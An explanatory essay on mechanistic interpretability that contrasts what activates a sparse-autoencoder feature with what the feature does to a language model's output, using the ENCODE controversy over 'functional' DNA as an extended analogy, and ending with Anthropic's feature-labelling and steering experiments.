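# Activation versus function when interpreting features in AI models

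## What a feature is, and what it means for one to be active

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Developers design the training process but don't write these computations by hand, and training produces no account of how they work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of studying a network as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal. In language models, many researchers use features as the parts. Features are patterns of internal activity that appear when the text contains some recognisable thing, such as a legal citation or a mention of food.

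It is fairly easy to see that a feature activates on text about food. Whether the feature affects what the model writes is a separate question that requires different methods. Biologists have argued over a similar question since 2012, when a large project assigned a function to 80 percent of human DNA because that DNA was biochemically active.

### From text to a running total

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (thousands in a large model) that also reflects the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a "river" mentioned a few words before. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's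 vector separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step at layer ℓ, in slightly different notation, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The running total h is the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales the total and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

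Every component reads its input from this total and adds its output to it, so one layer can affect a later one only through the total. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. Like much of the field, it takes the picture of a shared channel from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This is convenient for researchers, who can record the residual stream at any layer, or change the vector there, let the remaining layers run as usual, and observe the output.

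### Why researchers look for directions

Each MLP contains many neurons. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, then adds that number times one fixed vector back to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Neurons often seem to respond to more than one thing, which makes them a less obvious choice of part to study. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

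One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in a vector. Each feature present contributes an arrow in its direction, which is longer when the feature is more strongly present, and these arrows add up to the vector. In n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so there is room for many more features than dimensions. The drawback is interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time.

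*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Suppose a system must store amounts of red, green and blue in two numbers. It can give red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. A dark red, with a third of the full amount of red and nothing else, is stored as (1/3, 0), but so is a salmon colour with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If at most two of the three colours may be present at once, salmon cannot occur and (1/3, 0) can only mean dark red. The first number still changes with the amounts of red, green and blue alike, so a researcher watching it alone would see a polysemantic neuron.

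The structure of the residual stream is a further reason to think in terms of directions. One could mix its coordinates with an invertible transformation and undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically. Elhage and colleagues conclude that nothing makes the individual coordinates of such a space special, so a meaningful direction may point anywhere.

Researchers again disagree about how badly neurons mix unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main role when positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that most neurons have a small number of roles and that some are genuinely polysemantic.

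### Sparse autoencoders

The model comes with no list of its directions, so researchers have to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activity recorded at one place in the model. The SAE learns to rewrite each recorded vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Let x be the recorded vector. For each feature i the SAE has an encoder vector eᵢ, an offset cᵢ and a direction dᵢ, and it learns all of these in training. The encoder computes

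fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. When it is above zero, the feature is active. The decoder then builds an approximation of x,

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

in which b is a constant vector. Whatever the sum misses, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training tries to make the following quantity small, which Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give in equivalent notation:

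‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is a penalty on activation, weighted by the constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of x. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) notes that without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input without separating it into features.

For example, consider a vector of three numbers, x = (3, 5, 0.5), and two features with directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1). For simplicity, let each encoder vector equal its feature's direction, both offsets be −0.8, and b be zero.

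- Feature 1: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 0.5 = 5.8, and 5.8 − 0.8 = 5. The feature is active, with activation 5.
- Feature 2: 0 × 3 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. ReLU turns this into 0, so the feature is inactive.
- Reconstruction: 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0).
- Error: (3, 5, 0.5) − (3, 4, 0) = (0, 1, 0.5), with squared length 1.25.

With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the total is 1.75. Training would keep adjusting the directions, encoder vectors and offsets to lower the average total over a very large number of recorded vectors.

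Real dictionaries usually have many more features than x has numbers. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded vectors, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. They also point out that the training objective rewards an accurate copy of x and few active features, but contains no term for what a direction does to the model's output. An SAE can therefore find a direction that later layers hardly use, as long as the direction helps rebuild x. For the same reason, a feature's effect on the output can serve as an independent check on the feature.

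The word "feature" has more than one meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, as a property that people can understand, or as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last without committing to it. All three definitions concern what the model represents, whereas an entry in an SAE's dictionary is an estimate of that, which may be good or bad. Sharkey and colleagues call the dictionary entry a "latent" to distinguish the two. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both, and claims about how many features are active, labelled or important are usually about dictionary entries.

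### How a feature gets its label

Training produces thousands of features that are numbered but not named. The simplest way to name one is to run the model over a large collection of text, record the feature's activation throughout, and pull out the passages where it is highest. A person or another language model then writes a short description of what these passages have in common, which becomes the feature's label. Shu and colleagues call the selection step MaxAct. In one of their examples, the text that strongly activates a feature includes a passage on how cooking changes starch, and "food" is a natural label for that feature. The method relies on sparsity, because if a feature is inactive on nearly all text, there is a fair chance that the passages that activate it share a single pattern. Researchers can then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activation on text that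 wasn't used to write the label.

### Ablation and steering

Ablating a feature means removing its contribution while the model runs. In zero ablation, the researcher sets the feature's activation to zero, which for an SAE feature means changing the vector x to x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ. In the example above, ablating feature 1 gives (3, 5, 0.5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0, 1, 0.5). Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over some dataset. If that average were 1, the researcher would subtract only 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and get (0.6, 1.8, 0.5). Cirillo and colleagues also list interchange ablation, which uses the activation from a run on a different input, and the choice among these methods can change the result. The remaining layers then run on x′ instead of x, and the researcher computes M(x′) − M(x), where M is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct next token.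 Since the input text is the same in both runs, this difference is the causal effect of the ablation on that input.

Steering, by contrast, adds a feature or strengthens one that is already there. The operation is x′ = x + αdᵢ, where the researcher chooses the strength α. Steering the example with feature 2 at strength 4 gives (3, 5, 0.5) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 5, 4.5). Researchers commonly repeat the addition at every token while the model generates text, then read the text to see how it has changed. Feature 2 was inactive on this input, so zero ablation had no contribution to remove, but steering can still show what the feature's direction does to the output.

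### Causes and consequences of activation

Sharkey and colleagues observe that a description of a component can cover what causes it to activate or what happens afterward, and they prefer a description that covers both. In the equations for an SAE feature, the encoder vector and offset determine when the feature activates. The direction dᵢ is what an active feature stands for in the residual stream, and the feature's effects depend on later layers. Those layers take x as input, not fᵢ(x), which exists only in the SAE.

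So a feature can be strongly active and have no effect on the output. In the example, feature 1 has an activation of 5, and ablating it changes the vector from (3, 5, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0.5). If every later component uses only the third number (leaving aside the rescaling that real models apply before each layer), the output stays the same. If a later component uses the first number instead, its input falls from 3 to 0, and the output may well change. The text, the activation and the label would be the same in both cases.

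Researchers can also describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. One method that Shu and colleagues review compares the feature's direction with the vectors that the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. For their food feature, the highest-scoring words include "food", "consumer" and "products", which fits the label. This method captures only the direction's direct effect on the final scores. A feature may also act indirectly, by changing what later layers compute, and researchers need an intervention such as ablation or steering to measure that.

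What activates a feature need not match what the feature does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output for both a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, and the automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

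## The dispute over how much of the human genome is functional

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion bases, the chemical letters A, C, G and T. Little more than one percent of it codes for proteins. Some of the rest clearly matters to the organism, such as the regulatory regions that control when a cell uses a gene. But for decades many biologists thought most of it was "junk DNA", a term that the geneticist Susumu Ohno promoted in 1972 for DNA that an organism could do without.

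The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) began in 2003 to try to find every functional element in the genome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy*, 442 researchers worked on its main production phase, which ended in 2012 with 30 papers. In the central paper, *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the ENCODE Project Consortium assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 percent of the genome. Critics replied that the consortium had measured activity and called it function.

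### What ENCODE measured

A cell uses only part of its DNA, and using a stretch of it leaves physical traces. The cell copies some stretches into RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, in a process called transcription. It also winds its DNA around proteins called histones and attaches small chemical tags to these proteins, in patterns that differ between active and inactive regions. Where the DNA is loosely packed, other proteins can reach it, including transcription factors, which attach to short sequences and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes.

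The consortium looked for these traces with about two dozen types of laboratory test, or assay, across 147 cell types. Its main results were as follows.

| Trace | How researchers detected it | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Sequence the RNA in a cell and match it to the genome | 62% |
| Tagged histones | Use an antibody to pull out DNA attached to histones with a given tag, then sequence it | 56.1% |
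| Open chromatin (loosely packed DNA) | Apply an enzyme, DNase I, that cuts DNA most easily where the packing is loose | 15.2% |
| Bound transcription factors and similar proteins | Use an antibody to pull out DNA attached to a given protein, then sequence it | 8.1% |

The consortium also mapped methylation, a chemical tag on the DNA itself, but its tally gives no separate share for it.

The four shares add up to 141.4 percent because many stretches show several traces. The consortium reached 80.4 percent by counting each base once if it showed at least one trace in at least one type of cell. A base that turned up in a single assay on a single cell line therefore counted as much as one that turned up everywhere. This total can only grow as researchers add assays and cell types, and the consortium expected it to grow, since it had tested only 119 of about 1,800 known transcription factors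 and related proteins.

The traces were mostly reliable. The consortium set thresholds based on how well repeat experiments agreed, and it left regions with untrustworthy signals out of most analyses. It counted 80 percent of the genome as functional because it defined a functional element as any segment that encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature".

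Stricter criteria gave much lower figures, which the 2012 paper also reports:

- Without RNA and the broadest histone marks, the share falls to 44.2 percent.
- Open chromatin and protein-bound regions together cover 19.4 percent.
- The most conservative count is 8.5 percent. It includes only the short sequences that a bound transcription factor recognises, and "footprints", small patches that a protein shields from the cutting enzyme.

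The consortium assumed it had found about half of the elements in this last group. It therefore doubled 8.5 percent to 17, added 2.9 percent for the exons of protein-coding genes (the parts that remain in the finished RNA), and concluded that at least 20 percent of the genome, and probably much more, takes part in these specific functions.

Public attention focused on the 80 percent figure. A news article in *Science* announced a "eulogy for junk DNA", and *The Lancet*'s editors wrote that the DNA between genes was full of elements that control them. Doolittle and Brunet (2017) quote both in *On causal roles and selected effects* as examples of the reception that provoked evolutionary biologists.

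### Two concepts of function

The best-known attack was *On the immortality of television sets*, published by Dan Graur and colleagues in 2013. Much of its argument relies on a distinction philosophers of biology had drawn decades earlier.

The selected-effect function of a part is the effect that explains why the part is there. Animals have hearts because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring, so pumping blood is the heart's selected-effect function. Hearts also make sounds and add to body weight, but neither effect explains why hearts exist.

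The causal-role function of a part is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system, an account the philosopher Robert Cummins set out in 1975. An investigator picks any capacity, breaks it down into simpler ones, and asks which parts supply them. The parts' history doesn't matter. If the capacity is a doctor's ability to diagnose a faulty valve with a stethoscope, the sounds of the heart have a causal-role function.

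Graur and colleagues apply the distinction to DNA with two copies of the sequence TATAAA. Natural selection has preserved one copy because a transcription factor binds to it and starts the transcription of a gene. The other copy arose by chance mutation. The transcription factor binds to it too, but no transcription follows and the organism is neither better nor worse off. A binding assay gives the same result for both copies. Both could be said to have the causal role of binding the factor, but only the preserved copy has binding as its selected-effect function. With four possible bases at each position, a given six-letter sequence should appear by chance about once in every 4⁶ = 4,096 positions, or more than 700,000 times in a random sequence of three billion bases, so many accidental copies are to be expected.

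Graur later put the objection more bluntly in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*. If every effect were a function, then when a car hits a pedestrian, injuring the pedestrian would be a function of the hood, and denting the hood would be a function of the pedestrian.

The critics say that ENCODE used the causal-role concept where biologists normally mean selected effects. But most of the assays did not establish even a causal role. Causal-role function requires a contribution to some capacity, and these assays only detect a trace that often accompanies such a contribution. Finding that an enzyme can cut the DNA at some site does not establish that the site helps the cell do anything. Some ENCODE experiments did provide evidence about causal roles, but they covered a tiny part of the 80 percent. In one, the consortium inserted a sample of predicted enhancers, which are regulatory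 regions that raise the activity of a gene, into mice and fish, and over half were active there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions an ENCODE study in which researchers mutated specific binding sites and checked whether gene expression changed.

Doolittle and Brunet separate the issues with three questions about any stretch of DNA:

1. Does it have any detectable effect, beyond being present and having a certain sequence?
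2. Does that effect currently help the organism survive or reproduce?
3. Does past selection for that effect explain why the DNA is there, or why it has the sequence it has?

DNA has a selected-effect function only if the answer to all three questions is yes. In their view, ENCODE addressed only the first question, and even careful experiments that remove an element and record the biochemical results often leave the second unanswered.

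### Inferring function from activity

Critics also faulted ENCODE's logic. Known genes and regulatory regions show certain biochemical traces, and ENCODE inferred that other DNA with those traces is functional too. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because DNA without a function could show the same traces.

Scientists use activity as evidence of function, not as proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often nonfunctional DNA is also active. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the genome is functional and that all of it is active. If 78 percent of the nonfunctional DNA is also active, total activity is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.78 = 0.802, close to ENCODE's figure. Learning that a stretch of DNA is active then raises the probability that it is functional from 10 percent to only 0.10 / 0.802, or about 12 percent. If only 5 percent of the nonfunctional DNA were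 active, that probability would rise to 0.10 / 0.145, or about 69 percent.

So the argument depends on how much activity DNA shows when it has no function. Some activity is likely, because processes in cells are partly random and the machinery that copies DNA into RNA sometimes starts in the wrong place. The assays could not measure this baseline, but biologists have since estimated it by putting random DNA into cells.

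The consortium did have one good control, for transcription factors. It compared sites where a factor was bound with sites that had an equally suitable sequence but no sign of binding. In every case, the bound sites had changed less during mammalian evolution and varied less among living humans. Binding is therefore some evidence that selection preserves a site. For newly found RNAs, there was no genome-wide evidence that selection had preserved their sequences across mammals. Transcription was the largest class in the tally and had the weakest evidence of selection.

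### The gap between activity and conservation

If a stretch of DNA does something useful, mutations that damage it tend to disappear, because the organisms that carry them have fewer surviving offspring. Biologists call this purifying selection. Over millions of years, it keeps useful sequences more similar between species than sequences in which mutations do no harm. To measure this, researchers line up the genomes of many species and look for positions that have changed less than a neutral reference, which is DNA they believe is not under selection.

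By this measure, a small part of the human genome is under selection. The ENCODE paper itself cites estimates of 3 to 8 percent, and *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives a range of 3 to 15 percent, with the higher values coming from methods that allow for useful sequences that evolve quickly. Graur and colleagues called the gap between such figures and 80 percent the "ENCODE incongruity". If 80 percent of the genome is functional and selection protects at most 10 percent, then 70 percent or more must have functions that mutations never damage. The television sets in their title illustrate this problem, since a set could work forever without repair only if nothing could break it.

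A related argument is that a population can bear only so many harmful mutations. Every child carries new mutations. The more of the genome that must keep its exact sequence, the more of these mutations do harm, and the more offspring must die or fail to reproduce to keep the damage from building up. *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014), a reply by members of the consortium, cites an early estimate that selection could maintain no more than about 20 percent of our bases.

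The oldest argument for junk DNA rests on comparisons between species. Ohno observed in 1972 that the human genome is about 750 times as large as that of the bacterium *E. coli*. If the number of genes rose in proportion, humans would have about three million, but the 2012 ENCODE catalogue lists 20,687 protein-coding genes. Ohno added that lungfish and salamanders can have 36 times as much DNA as humans. The Japanese pufferfish has about an eighth as much DNA as humans but roughly the same number of protein-coding genes.

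Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk*, turned this comparison into a thought experiment in which ENCODE applies its assays to a genome much larger than ours, such as the lungfish's. If the number of functional elements stayed about the same, most of the lungfish's DNA would be junk or have at most a structural role. If the number rose with the size of the genome, then either lungfish are far more complex than humans, which few people believe, or they need many more elements to do the same jobs, or ENCODE's definition covers a great deal of DNA that biologists would not ordinarily call functional. More generally, the thought experiment is a way to check whether a count of functional parts rises merely because there is more material to count.

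Self-copying is also a good explanation for DNA that does nothing for the organism. About half of the human genome consists of transposable elements, which are sequences that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and the remains of such sequences. An element that copies itself efficiently will spread even if the organism gains nothing. Evolution has turned a few of these copies into regulatory regions. Doolittle and Brunet point out that this later use cannot explain why the rest accumulated, because selection does not favor sequences for uses they might acquire later.

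ENCODE's critics accept that extra DNA might be useful for its bulk, whatever its sequence, because the amount of DNA in a cell correlates with the size of the cell and its nucleus. But ENCODE and its publicists made a different claim, that most of the genome carries information about how to control genes.

### Arguments in ENCODE's defence

Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, reject the critics' use of conservation. They argue that although similarity between species is evidence of function, a lack of visible similarity is not evidence for or against it. Regulatory sequences can change a great deal and keep working, much as French *frère* and English *brother* look quite different but share an origin and a meaning. Some gene promoters, the regions where transcription starts, do the same job in distantly related animals even though their sequences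 are no longer recognisably similar.

They also argue that the way researchers measure conservation is circular. The neutral reference often consists of old transposable elements that mammals share. Researchers assume that these elements have no function, find that most of the genome changes at a similar rate, and conclude that most of the genome has no function either. That conclusion fails if the old elements are partly functional. Researchers can also only compare elements that they still recognise as related. This excludes the elements that changed the most, so the measured neutral rate is too low, and so is the resulting estimate of conserved DNA.

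These points weaken the lower estimates, and members of the consortium took them seriously. Kellis and colleagues report that 12 to 15 percent of the genome appears to be under constraint when methods use other reference sequences or allow for turnover. Studies of human populations suggest that another 4 to 11 percent may be under selection in our own lineage. Mattick and Dinger give good reasons to distrust the figure of 5 percent, but even the highest values in these two ranges add up to 26 percent, far below 80 percent.

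Mattick and Dinger's positive argument for function is that transcription follows precise patterns. Different cells transcribe different stretches, the patterns change as an embryo develops, and researchers who have tested individual noncoding RNAs have usually found some biological role. Mattick and Dinger count hundreds of such cases and consider them representative of the rest. But researchers tend to study the RNAs that look most promising, so the tested cases may not be typical. A precise pattern can also arise without a function. If only liver cells contain a certain transcription factor, an accidental binding site for it will be consistently active in liver cells and nowhere else.

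Mattick and Dinger reply that very large genomes result from duplicated chromosomes or from heavy loads of transposable elements, whose relevance is uncertain. They say that noncoding DNA broadly increases with developmental complexity, and they know of no complex organism with too little of it. The pufferfish is hard to reconcile with this view unless it counts as a much simpler animal than a human. Mattick and Dinger also suspect that some critics defend junk DNA because it can be used as an argument against intelligent design. That may be true, but the critics' motives don't affect how much of the genome is functional.

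Germain, Ratti and Boem (2014), in *Junk or functional DNA?*, defended ENCODE on different grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view, the project was part of biomedical discovery. Medical researchers want to know which parts of the genome might make a difference to something they care about, such as a disease. For that purpose, the causal-role concept is the right one and a sequence's evolutionary history is irrelevant. The incongruity then disappears, since nobody should expect the two concepts to apply to the same DNA.

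ENCODE's data help researchers interpret genetic variants linked to disease. Researchers find these variants by comparing the genomes of many people and noting which variants are more common in those with a disease. Of the variants they find, 88 percent lie outside the protein-coding sequence, where their effects are hard to guess. The consortium found that 34 percent of such variants fall in open chromatin, compared with about 23 percent of ordinary variants, and that 12 percent fall in regions bound by transcription factors, compared with about 6 percent. In one region with few genes, several variants linked to inflammatory disease lie in or near sites that are open in certain immune cells, which gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

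A catalogue used for discovery should include many candidates, because missing a useful one may mean missing a treatment, whereas following a false lead wastes only an experiment. But including a candidate does not establish that it has a function. Germain and colleagues justify the catalogue and the concept behind it, but one can accept their whole argument and still doubt that 80 percent of the genome contributes to anything of medical interest. The disease evidence also comes from open chromatin and bound proteins, which together cover 19.4 percent of the genome.

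### What the consortium conceded

The consortium's 2014 reply was conciliatory. Kellis and colleagues accepted that function has no universal definition, and they described three kinds of evidence for it and the weaknesses of each.

| Evidence | What researchers look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemical | Traces of molecular activity in a given type of cell | Activity may be noise, or a consequence of function elsewhere |
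| Evolutionary | Sequences that have changed less than expected | It misses functions that are recent, specific to humans, or robust to changes in sequence |
| Genetic | A change in the cell or organism after a mutation or deletion | It misses effects that are subtle, that occur only in rare conditions, or that a backup element covers |

"Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome" (2014) concedes most of what the critics had said about biochemical evidence. A biochemical trace is often a result of function rather than its cause, and some traces occur at random. For example, binding by GATA1, a transcription factor that red blood cells need, is essential at some enhancers, but GATA1 also binds many sites with no detectable enhancer activity or other sign of function.

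Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In their updated count, about 75 percent of the genome produces RNA of some kind. For one major class of RNA, where they could estimate amounts, 70 percent of the coverage came from transcripts present at less than about one copy per cell. Some noise should be expected, because a cell would have to devote a lot of resources to preventing or destroying every stray transcript. Coverage depends on resolution as well. Many assays mark regions of several hundred bases, while the sequence that a transcription factor recognises is usually 6 to 15 bases long, so they count the surrounding DNA along with the site itself.

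Stronger signals tended to come from more conserved DNA. Kellis and colleagues are therefore confident about regions with both a strong signal and strong conservation, and unsure about the much larger area with weak signals and little conservation. They no longer mention the 80.4 percent figure and offer no replacement. They call the public maps "far more important than any interim estimate" of the functional share.

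They did not accept conservation as the final test, and three regulatory regions near the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, support their view. The first is an enhancer backed by all the evidence, including clear biochemical traces and strong conservation. The second, next to a gene called HBG1, works as an enhancer in experiments and binds the expected proteins, but shows almost no conservation across mammals. The third has open chromatin but lacks conservation and fails the standard test for enhancers. It helps switch off the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults, a change that is specific to primates. A researcher who relied on conservation would have missed the second and third regions, and one who relied on the enhancer test would have missed the third.

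Later ENCODE publications use more careful terms. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, from 2020, presents a registry of 926,535 human "candidate *cis*-regulatory elements", regions that probably help to control nearby genes. They cover 7.9 percent of the genome. The project had far more data by then, as its second and third phases produced 9,239 experiments in more than 500 types of cell and tissue, including some from mice, according to *Perspectives on ENCODE*. The smaller share does not correct the earlier 80 percent, because the registry covers only regulatory elements and leaves out most transcribed DNA. But a region needs a combination of traces associated with gene regulation to enter the registry, and even then it is only a candidate. Researchers can test candidates by disabling them, and recent screens have disabled thousands of enhancers at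 a time.

Biologists still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. *Genomic indicators of gene function* treats junk as the null hypothesis, so anyone who claims that a stretch of DNA has a function has to demonstrate it. Mattick and Dinger would start from the observed activity and ask critics to show that it is noise.

### Effects without a selected function

If deleting a stretch of DNA changes the organism, the experiment shows that the stretch does something, but not that it has a selected-effect function. Doolittle and Brunet describe several ways a stretch can do something without having such a function.

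DNA can have a causal role in a disease without having been selected for that role, as in Huntington's disease. People develop this fatal brain disorder when a sequence of three bases repeats too many times within a certain gene. A biologist who wants to explain the disease has to mention the extra repeats, but nobody thinks that selection put them there to make people ill.

An element can also be necessary without ever having brought an advantage. Suppose that gene *h* makes a toxic product and gene *g* makes an antidote. Deleting *g* alone harms the organism, which makes *g* look important, but deleting both genes does no harm. If *g* already had its antidote effect by chance before *h* became toxic, selection never favoured *g* for that effect. Selection now preserves *g* because losing it would be harmful, but the organism is no better off than with neither gene.

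Finally, a part may have arisen for one reason and now serve a different purpose, which biologists call exaptation. Some transposable elements spread because they were good at copying themselves, and later began regulating a gene. Removing such an element today would harm the organism, but regulating the gene does not explain how the element got there.

### From genomes to AI models

The dispute can serve as an analogy for the study of features in AI models. A researcher who finds that a feature activates on text about food is in roughly the same position as a biologist who finds that a stretch of DNA is active in liver cells. They know when the feature or the DNA is active, but not yet whether it affects anything or why it is there.

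| Genome | AI model |
|---|---|
| A stretch of DNA | A feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) |
| A type of cell | A kind of input text |
| A biochemical trace in that cell | Activation on that text |
| The threshold for counting a signal | The activation above which a feature counts as active |
| A catalogue of elements | A dictionary of features with labels |
| Deleting or disabling a stretch | Ablating a feature |
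| Inserting an enhancer into a mouse to see what it switches on | Steering with a feature |
| Causal-role function | A contribution to some capacity of the model, such as predicting the next word |
| Selected-effect function | An effect that explains why training produced or kept the feature |
| Random DNA | A model with random weights, or another randomised control |
| The share of the genome with a function | The share of the model's activity or behaviour that the features account for |

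The comparison fails in three ways. First, a stretch of DNA exists whether or not anyone runs an assay on it, even though ENCODE's assays could misjudge it, while an SAE feature is the product of a tool that researchers trained. The genome has a fixed number of bases, so "80 percent of the genome" has a clear meaning even if "functional" does not. Researchers can train dictionaries of very different sizes on the same layer, as Bricken and colleagues did, so "80 percent of the features" describes only one dictionary, and another could give a different figure. A feature may also fail to affect the output because the SAE found a poor direction, even if the model uses a similar direction heavily.

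Causal effects are also far easier to measure in models than in organisms. A biologist who deletes an enhancer compares cells or animals that differ in other ways too, and may miss an effect that appears only in a rare type of cell. An ablation in a model can leave everything else the same, and researchers can repeat it for thousands of features and millions of texts. Some problems from the genome dispute remain, since another feature may compensate for the ablated one, and the effect may appear only on texts that nobody tried.

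The largest difference is how the parts arose. Natural selection acts on a population of organisms that copy their DNA with errors, and some variants leave more copies than others. Training usually starts with a single network with random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors on a batch of text. No variants compete, and features leave no descendants. Training also has no direct counterpart to conservation, the trace that lets biologists detect past selection without knowing what a sequence does. Researchers can still ask whether a feature's effect on the output reduced errors during training, and whether the weights behind the feature took their present values for that reason. To answer, they would need evidence from training, such as saved copies of the model from earlier stages, as well as an ablation of the finished model.

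## The case for describing features by what activates them

Researchers who build catalogues of features argue that the text that activates a feature is easy to collect for every feature at once, and that a label based on this text often predicts the feature's effects too. They rarely claim that a label describes everything a feature does. This work follows the approach of two papers from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Both papers tested some of their labels by intervening on the model.

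### The first catalogues

Bricken and colleagues began with features for concepts that a simple program can recognise. One is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The 81 percent figure measures specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. Specificity rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its activation is above 5.

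Sensitivity, conversely, is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. The Arabic feature did less well on this measure. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on all five examples of the prefix *al-*, the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a second feature for Arabic script was active on them instead.

Bricken and colleagues also checked the features' effects. Ablating the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding it at its highest recorded value made the model write text that matched the label. A feature for DNA sequences was also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence starts. DNA usually follows this punctuation, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting what came next.

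These features were hand-picked. To see how clear a typical one was, an author rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also tested whether labels written from activating text could predict a feature's effects, which in this one-layer model come almost entirely from its direct contribution to the logits. Claude received a label and judged whether the feature would make a given token more likely. Half of the tokens were the ones the feature promotes most, and half were random. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50. The labels carried some information about effects but left a good deal out.

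In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare labels with activating text, because no simple program can recognise text about a subject like brain science. It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). Strong activations matched the labels well and weak ones less so. The feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" was most active on references to the bridge, but also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

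*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply, in effect, that the largest activations influence the model most, so a label should describe those accurately first. That is reasonable for explaining the model's output, but less helpful for using the feature as a detector, since a low threshold would produce mostly false alarms.

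### Steering with labelled features

Templeton and colleagues then fixed individual features at high or negative values while the model generated text. They give each value as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation.

| Label | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | It mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
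| Errors in code | 3 | It produced an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | It ignored a bug and gave the output that working code would have produced |
| Addition | 5 | It reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
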